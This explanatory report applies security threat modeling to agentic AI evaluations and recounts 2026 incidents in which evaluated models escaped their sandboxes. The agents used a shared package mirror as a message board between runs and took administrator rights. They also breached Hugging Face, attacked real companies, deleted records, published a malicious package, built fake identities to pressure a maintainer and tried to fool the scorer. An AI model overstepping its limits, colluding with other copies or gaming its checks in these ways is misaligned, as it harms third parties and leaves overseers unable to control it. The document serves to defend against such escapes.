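# Threat modeling an AI evaluation environment when the model under test is the insider threat

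## What an agentic evaluation consists of, and what threat modeling asks about it

In an agentic evaluation, an AI model works through a multi-step task using tools such as a command line or a browser, while the people running the test record what it does and decide whether it succeeded. AI developers run such evaluations before they release a model, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. Both want to know what the model can do and what safeguards it needs. Threat modeling is an older practice from computer security. It involves writing down what in a system deserves protection, whom to protect it from, what could happen to it and what to do about that, preferably before anything has gone wrong.

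Security engineers who threat-model an AI system mostly consider attacks by outsiders. In July 2026, evaluators got a reason to consider attacks by the model too. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

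### One run, from prompt to verdict

One example of an agentic evaluation is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target machine. Someone writes a task prompt that describes the target, the goal and, ideally, the scope (the systems and actions that the test authorises). The harness, which is the software that runs the test, sends the evaluated model this prompt and a list of tools it may call. It sends them through the model's API, the interface that other programs use to reach the model.

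The model usually runs on separate servers and returns text through an API. When that text contains a request to run a command, the harness runs the command in the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and returns the output to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times, until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget. The sandbox therefore contains the effects of the model's commands rather than the model itself.

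One question in threat modeling is how isolated the evaluation environment is. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes the company's setup at the time. Each run got its own container, an isolated part of a machine, with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied with the workload. Some tasks ran without internet or tools, while others needed web pages or software packages. The containers got packages from an internal mirror, a server that supplies public software so that containers don't have to contact the public registries. Some workloads had a cache for web pages, with centrally enforced rules.

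The cybersecurity benchmark in use that July was ExploitGym. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that it consists of 898 problems built from real software flaws, each of which gives the agent a known flaw and requires working attack code. The sandbox's only route to the internet was a proxy that fetched and stored the packages the tests needed. This design is fairly restrictive, but it doesn't fully isolate the agent, because the agent needs to install software to do much of the work the evaluator wants to measure.

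Once the agent stops, a scorer decides whether the run succeeded. For a flag, a short program can compare the submitted string with an answer key. Other tasks need a test suite, a second model or a person to judge the result. A scorer that looks only at the final string gives full marks to an agent that found the answer key instead of breaking into the target. In July, the agents reached a database that held the benchmark's solutions.

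The harness also records the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' replies in a transcript, which it stores where human reviewers can read it. They seldom read all of it, so it matters what they look for. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook that helps developers of the most capable models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It provides for enough staff and engineering support to inspect results for software bugs and refusals that might have artificially lowered a score. A reviewer with those instructions looks for runs that went worse than they should have. To catch a run that went suspiciously well, or that touched a machine outside its scope, the reviewer has to look for different evidence in the transcript.

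### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

Developers train released models to refuse requests such as those for attack code. They also add classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and may add a system prompt with standing instructions and an automatic review of risky actions. Evaluators who measure capability deliberately remove much of this protection.

Some evaluators turn off a model's safeguards because a low score could otherwise mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it has the skill and declined to use it. A developer deciding how strong its safeguards need to be has to know which, since a determined user may talk the model out of its refusals and a thief who has copied the model can train them away. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers, to estimate the most that a model could do. In a 2026 evaluation, AISI's testers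 also "had switched off the safety filters on purpose" to probe raw capability, according to a commentator in SecurityBrief UK.

The EU Code commits developers who sign it to this practice. They must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, for instance by giving it more computing time, better tools and further training. They must also give evaluation teams the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The same clause requires signatories to consider the risks to model security that such access creates and to take suitable security measures for the evaluations.

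An evaluation environment thus has to contain an agent that is both abler and less restrained than the one most customers will meet. What remains is the sandbox, the network rules, the permissions attached to each credential and whoever is watching. The models in the July incident had none of OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards, system prompts or review systems, and OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is a company's judgement of its own product in a situation that did not arise, so it deserves some discount. But whatever those layers would have caught, the environment had to catch without them. (Evaluators need not give up everything. A classifier that no longer blocks the model's output can still raise an alarm about it.)

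### The four questions

"Threat model" has two meanings in discussions of AI. In AI policy, it often means a story about how a model might lead to some large harm. The EU Code calls that "risk modelling" because threat modelling "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". The cybersecurity meaning is the useful one for an evaluation environment, and it comes with a method.

Adam Shostack (2024) reduces threat modeling to four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. He refined their wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to rephrase them.

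Shostack begins with "What are we working on?" and prefers this to "What are we building?", which tends to bring every existing part of a system into the analysis. He advises each team to concentrate on its own part, and warns in a footnote that the larger the view of a system, the less of the analysis is actionable. This is sensible for an ordinary product but fits an evaluation less well. One team may write the tasks and the harness while another runs the package mirror and a third runs the servers that host the model, and an agent with a working computer can look for the places where their parts meet. Shostack calls dangers that appear only when parts combine "compositional threats", and July's was one. The agents' main way out was the package mirror, a shared service that belonged to no particular task. An evaluator's answer to the opening question should therefore include every service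 that a run can reach, whoever owns it.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack leaves out the word "threat" so that people without security training can answer too. OpenAI had an answer before July 2026. It says its network controls addressed risks including uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into which model had done what on the network. These worries are reasonable, but they all concern how the agent uses the network and don't include the possibility that it might attack the mirror.

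Shostack answers "What are we going to do about it?" with four possible responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. An evaluator can eliminate a risk by running a task with no network, and can accept that an agent may wreck its own sandbox because the sandbox is disposable. Transfer, which in business usually means insurance or a contract, is a poor fit when the harm falls on a third party who never agreed to take part in the test.

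The last question is "Did we do a good job?" At first it covered little more than whether a diagram existed and whether the team had found some threats. Shostack now uses it to ask whether the work was effective and efficient. For evaluators, the answer soon goes out of date, because an environment's success in containing last year's model is weak evidence that it will contain this year's. Evaluators often run the test to find out how much has changed.

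Three older tools help answer these questions. A data-flow diagram, which software designers were already drawing in the 1970s, answers the first one by showing a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the flows between them. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set out at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six threat types (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). A team uses it to ask what can go wrong at each point of the diagram. An attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the same year, starts from an adversary's goal and splits it into the conditions for reaching it. This helps a team see which control would block the most routes.

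### The model as insider

All of these tools need an adversary, who is usually someone outside the system. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), for example, includes data poisoning and indirect prompt injection in its list of what makes AI different from other software. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the material a model learns from; in indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In both, the AI system is the victim, and the defender tries to keep hostile input away from it. When the evaluated model is the possible adversary, the dangerous flow is from the model to its surroundings, and the defender tries to keep the agent's actions within bounds.

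Both descriptions can apply at once, since an agent that follows a malicious instruction is also acting against its owner. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a compromised model and a misaligned one, meaning one whose aims differ from its developer's, may behave alike in practice. But misalignment can emerge from training with no attacker involved, and a defender who only filters inputs has no protection against it.

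The seventh edition of Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential for someone with authorised access to an organisation's critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. Assets can be people, information, technology or buildings. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, similarly includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and lists negligence as one form of unintentional threat.

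An evaluated model has authorised access by design, because the evaluator gave it a shell, credentials and a route to the package mirror. The Carnegie Mellon definition of insider threat includes unintentional threats, so the evaluator can treat the model as one without first deciding whether it meant harm.

Only some of the human practice carries over. The guide draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, so its statistics describe people. Its advice on hiring, workplace stress and dismissal has no obvious use in a sandbox. But its advice to know the critical assets, separate duties, grant the least privilege that a job needs and control how data leaves carries over almost unchanged. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), an essay on what personnel security can teach about AI, argues that conventional cyber security "cannot be the answer to the problem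 of AI insiders". This goes too far for an evaluation environment, because conventional security makes up most of what is left once the evaluator has removed the model's own safeguards.

Official definitions differ on whether a model can be an insider. The American ones refer to "an individual" or to "his or her" access. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, and added a section on AI. The threats that Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes from that section all come from humans: employees who poison training data, alter a model or leak secrets through unapproved AI tools, and outsiders who deceive staff with AI-written messages and deepfakes. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide leaves out the risk that AI systems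 themselves create. It quotes Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, who would extend the word "insider" to "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise".

The EU Code counted AI models among insider threats a year before the incident. Its glossary defines these threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive organisational resources, and also includes accidental leakage of a model. Its examples include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and a model that copies itself out. Measure 6.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires signatories to name the threat actors they intend to defend against, including insiders. An appendix says insider threats include "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", and prescribes sandboxes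 against exfiltration and checks of training data against sabotage.

This wording is welcome for evaluators but too narrow in two ways. First, the Code's security commitment is mainly about preventing the theft or release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whereas an evaluation environment also holds answer keys and credentials, and may have a path to other people's computers. The Code covers cyberattacks elsewhere, and gives signatories five days to report a serious breach in which their model was involved. Second, the definition uses the word "hostile", and the only accident it includes is a leaked model, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server merely because the answer to its task might be there. Evaluators do better to combine the two traditions, counting models as possible insiders, as the EU Code does, and including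 unintentional harm, as the American definitions have long done.

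## What went wrong in the evaluation incidents published in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an AI agent whose owner it didn't know. Five days later OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing. Anthropic then searched its old transcripts and reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. In the first week of August AISI, Meta and (for a second time) OpenAI reported more incidents. In every case the evaluated model misused legitimate access while trying to finish an assigned task.

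The cases differ in whether the agent's internet access was blocked. OpenAI had blocked the direct connection, but the agents found a way around the block. Anthropic mistakenly believed that a contractor's environment had no internet access. AISI had deliberately allowed access.

### Sealed but bypassed: OpenAI

The problems began in training runs, weeks before the evaluation that made the news. They centred on the package mirror, which was OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. The first file that agents are known to have written there dates from 20 April, according to OpenAI.

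On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through the mirror and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May more agents had found such notes and were adding their own, using the mirror as a message board. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared set of credentials for the mirror. The runs were meant to be isolated from one another, and each one probably looked isolated if you examined only its container.

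Also on 13 May, an agent with internet access through the web cache searched Hugging Face for a file its task needed, using an access token that a Hugging Face user had left publicly exposed. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using what they had read on the board. The same day, other agents used more of these exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face through the web cache. Agents were therefore acting on Hugging Face without authorisation more than eight weeks before the breach, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the breach.

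OpenAI says one of its internal teams observed an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access, in late May. This was arguably the most valuable of the missed signals because it showed both things the July attack used, a channel between runs and a way to reach the internet. But the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

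On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning inside the research environment, and this time the signal reached the responders. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

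OpenAI doesn't give their reasoning. One guess is that an alert about scanning looked like a sign that the test was working, because a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to produce scanning and break-ins. If so, the evaluation lacked a clear distinction between attacks on the assigned target and attacks on everything else.

The agents kept control of the mirror for another week, until the volume of their activity made it fail late on 4 July. No one took it offline until then. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to a full administrator-level compromise. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without the shared login, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

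Agents regained access to the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online. The repair had addressed one specific flaw and one credential, but every run could still reach a service that could reach the internet, and the agents found other flaws in that service. That afternoon they also had a message board again. Some of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was up, so its training had in effect included practice.

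The attack then went quickly:

- **9 July:** Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One tried to reach the internet from there, and OpenAI's network controls refused. It got out through the mirror instead.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.
- **11 July:** Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers.
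- **12 July:** Less than 13 hours after controlling a single server process, they had administrative or host-level access in several of the company's clusters.
- **13 July:** The activity at Hugging Face ended. By then agents had run code on 41 of its production workers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, its internal network and its staff messaging system.

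The agents also passed through other people's systems on the way. In a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services, two of which the agents used to relay traffic or store data. A customer of the cloud company Modal had also left an evaluation application open to the public, and the agents used it as a launchpad.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never took part, and those that did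 were often stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

METR's figures come with limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own handling of the affair were out of scope. There is therefore independent evidence for what the agents did during the attack, but the story of the signals missed in May and June rests on OpenAI's word. (It is hardly a flattering story, which counts in its favour.)

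OpenAI found out late and partly by accident. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests, which turned out to come from agents attacking OpenAI's own research cluster. The agents had gained administrator access there, some of them with keys that earlier agents had left in the mirror. On 20 July responders searching the agents' files found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

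OpenAI said in that first announcement that its security team discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face and concerned a different target. The post of 21 July doesn't mention the alert of 27 June or the sightings in May. Both appeared in the technical report of 26 August, where OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had also described a separate case the day before the July post, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, the code-hosting site.

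### The same attack seen from Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from the evaluator. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts through security alerts. The system identified the attack by connecting several alerts, none of which was enough to reveal it alone. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. This suggests that severe signals had not always reached someone that quickly before.

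The victim's investigators then tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The attacking models, by contrast, were running without their usual safeguards. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, and ran it on their own hardware.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and Schneier (2026) reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline starts two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise of Hugging Face because it includes the agents' preparations on the launchpad, from which Hugging Face recovered logs. Fortune (2026) reported from the same timeline that most of the actions failed. A defender who judged the attack by its failure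 rate would have seriously underestimated it, because the agents could fail thousands of times and keep trying.

According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. The loss to customers was narrow, but the list of internal credentials and code repositories in OpenAI's report is much longer, and a less single-minded attacker could have done a great deal with them. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the benchmark's solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In both explanations, the agents went to Hugging Face's servers for information about their own test.

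### Believed sealed but open: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at Irregular

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified the contractor and the three affected organisations, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the total as six runs out of the 141,006 that the company reviewed.

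All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also placed no limit on where the model could look for the flag.

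Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In all four transcripts, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but none of the runs stopped because of this.

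Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

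Anthropic's three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, required less skill than OpenAI's. Anthropic says its models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and found no complex vulnerabilities. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for someone to notice, but nobody was watching live and nobody read the transcripts closely afterwards. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic says it could have helped to test every internet path before the evaluation, monitor the logs in real time, and review transcripts or network records more thoroughly.

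In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic responded by searching a much wider set of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for traces of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring, but the reviewer was again a model. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident because they accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment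 was simulated, so the count of seven is best treated as a minimum.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its later assessment puts much more weight on the models' reasoning, though the company still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Other developers, including OpenAI, had used the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during Irregular's capture-the-flag tests, which were also meant to be isolated. In one test, the fictional target's name again matched a real domain and the model exploited a real website, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 5 August.

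A press report on 6 August said that a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the internal systems of an unidentified company. Meta then confirmed to Fortune that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability during a test by Irregular. The News carried Meta's statement, which likewise blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive actions in the real world.

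Irregular's position resembles that of OpenAI's package mirror: many parties depended on it, and one mistake there affected models from three developers.

### Open by choice: AISI

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that imitate real ones. In late July it was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and a total of 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that kept it away from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have it.

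According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These numbers are small, and much of the activity traces back to one long-running agent, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models.

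That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert people.

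Agents in separate runs also made contact with each other at AISI, as they had at OpenAI. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and acted on them. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what its agents had left, whereas OpenAI could wipe its own mirror.

On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was by far the quickest response of the three, but it came up to three days after the behaviour began. Nothing was checking whether the agents stayed within scope, so detection depended on the agent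 having chosen a conspicuous route.

AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had a reason to do so four days before the runs in question began, when OpenAI announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into another company during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's agents had to get internet access without permission, but AISI gave that access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

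Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, but found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". He is right about the network. The virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's systems, but nothing comparable protected anyone else.

### Comparing the three conditions

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic at Irregular | AISI |
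|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Closed, except through shared services | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known extent | About 700 agents in the attack | 7 runs, 4 incidents | 10 runs, 19 actions |
| Earliest known internet misuse | 13 May 2026 | January 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| What led the evaluator to it | Alert about an attack on its own cluster, 19 July | Transcript searches from 23 July | Alert about unusual traffic, 28 July |
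| Contact between separate runs | Yes, through the package mirror | None found | Yes, through GitHub |

These counts (10 in 122 for AISI and 6 in 141,006 for Anthropic) can't be compared as rates of misbehavior because their denominators measure different things. AISI's agents all had internet access and worked on two hard challenges. Anthropic's figure covers every run in which the model *could* have obtained access, across many kinds of task, and most of those runs may never have had an open connection. No one has published the number that would allow a fair comparison.

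Sealing the environment clearly helped. OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown software flaws and a lot of computing time to get as far as Claude got with open network access, and they set off alerts on the way. Such alerts are an underrated benefit of a closed network, because if a sandbox should have no internet access, one successful outside connection proves that something is wrong. In AISI's environment such connections were normal, so only an unusual one stood out. At Irregular, an alarm on outside connections would have exposed the mistake in the first affected run.

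But the seal also made a failure more serious. The agents that got past OpenAI's controls had learned to attack infrastructure along the way, and they shared what they had learned. The direct network block worked as intended on 9 July, and daily tests could have confirmed that, but it made no difference because of the mirror.

Nobody caught the agents by watching the evaluation itself in any of the three cases. General security tools raised the alarm at OpenAI and AISI, and Anthropic investigated only after a competitor's disclosure. The evidence was usually in the transcripts, where models had written in plain language that they were attacking real or out-of-scope systems.

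### Officials and outside reviewers

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Intent would be hard to prove because nobody at OpenAI directed an agent at Hugging Face. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that prosecutors could prove intent against Morris, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

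On 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the case, questioning the company's containment, real-time detection and governance for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Meta would have a weak defence in saying that the faulty environment was Irregular's, because the developer still decides who may run its model without safeguards and what to check first. Anthropic chose not to rely on that defence, and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone.

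METR has become the usual outside reviewer. It finished its work on OpenAI in August. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. When AISI published its report, it was still settling the scope of a METR review.

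These reviews depend on the goodwill of the organisations under review. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

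## Describing the evaluated model as an adversary

A threat model needs a description of the adversary, because a control that stops a careless employee may do little against a patient burglar. This table lists six properties worth recording about an evaluated model, with entries suited to a cyber evaluation of a leading model. An evaluator testing a much weaker model could relax some of the entries. A harmless-looking task is a poor reason to do so, since one of the early attempts to get out through OpenAI's package mirror came from an agent whose task was to fill in a spreadsheet.

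| Property | What to assume |
|---|---|
| Capability | It can find unknown flaws in any software it can reach |
| Knowledge | It has read everything public about the test, and some of its conclusions are wrong |
| Access | Everything its credentials permit, whether or not the task needs it |
| Motive | To have the task marked as solved, with worse motives possible |
| Persistence | It uses its whole budget and treats a refusal as an obstacle |
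| Copies | As many as the evaluator launches, able to share what they learn |

### Capability, knowledge and access

Evaluators test a new model because nobody yet knows what it can do, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so the previous model's performance is an unreliable guide to the capability a threat model should assume. AISI used roughly that guide when it accepted open internet access. OpenAI now advises assuming that models may find new flaws, exploit them and attack the security controls. Many agents will be less capable than that (Claude relied on weak passwords), but underestimating a model is the worse error because it can compromise a third party's data, while overestimating it makes the evaluation somewhat less convenient and realistic.

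A group of agents may also be more capable than any of its members. METR thinks the agents on OpenAI's message board reached results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

An evaluator should write down what the prompt and public documents would lead the model to believe, including anything false, such as the statement in Anthropic's prompts that there was no internet access. At OpenAI, the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag captured in an unintended way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI used no such scorer, and that the agents could have received full marks by submitting flags they had already worked out by other means. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that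 work.

Models also form views on whether they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. A model may behave better than it would elsewhere if it correctly suspects a test, and it may attack a real company if it wrongly thinks everything is part of one.

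CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, divides access into whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do once it gets there. In its example, a consumer's AI assistant cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The assistant had legitimate access to the booking system and no limit on whose bookings it could change, so no sandbox would have stopped it.

An agent can also mistake being able to reach a system for having permission to use it. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company it found was in scope partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. The access entry should therefore record what each connection or credential gives access to and who owns that resource.

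### Persistence and copies

OpenAI had trained the model that drove the July attack to be highly persistent, and says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Evaluators often ask models to be persistent. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog found the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" in AISI's published system prompt.

An instruction to stay in scope is a weak safeguard. Anthropic replayed the Claude Mythos 5 transcript from points near the model's harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. An evaluator who states the scope only once, at the start of a thirty-hour run, shouldn't expect the instruction to have much effect by the end.

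Some of this persistence comes from the harness. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after it had accidentally made its target unreachable, and tried seven more times later in the run, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness kept it going. Anthropic also replayed the run of its unreleased research model with one of the easiest controls to add, an instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

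Even rare behaviour is likely to appear when many copies of a model are run, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If an agent goes out of scope with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, that chance is 63% for 1,000 runs and 99% for 5,000.

The runs aren't really independent, either. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. All four Opus 4.7 runs, for example, mistook the same real company for their target. Copies can also pass on what they find. METR describes an agent at OpenAI that gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then coordinated much of the work on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it. After a few agents found a way into Hugging Face,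 over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in.

### The dispute over motive

Anthropic had reasons in July to call its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, so they could arguably be excused for mistaking real systems for simulated ones. They kept to the assigned task and showed no sign of a goal of their own, and the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

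The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* disputed this view and interpreted the same incidents as a model pursuing a goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

In September Anthropic largely came to agree. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

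The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which published the malicious package. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. This gap is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included a statement that there was no internet and would have led any reader to discount some of the signs.

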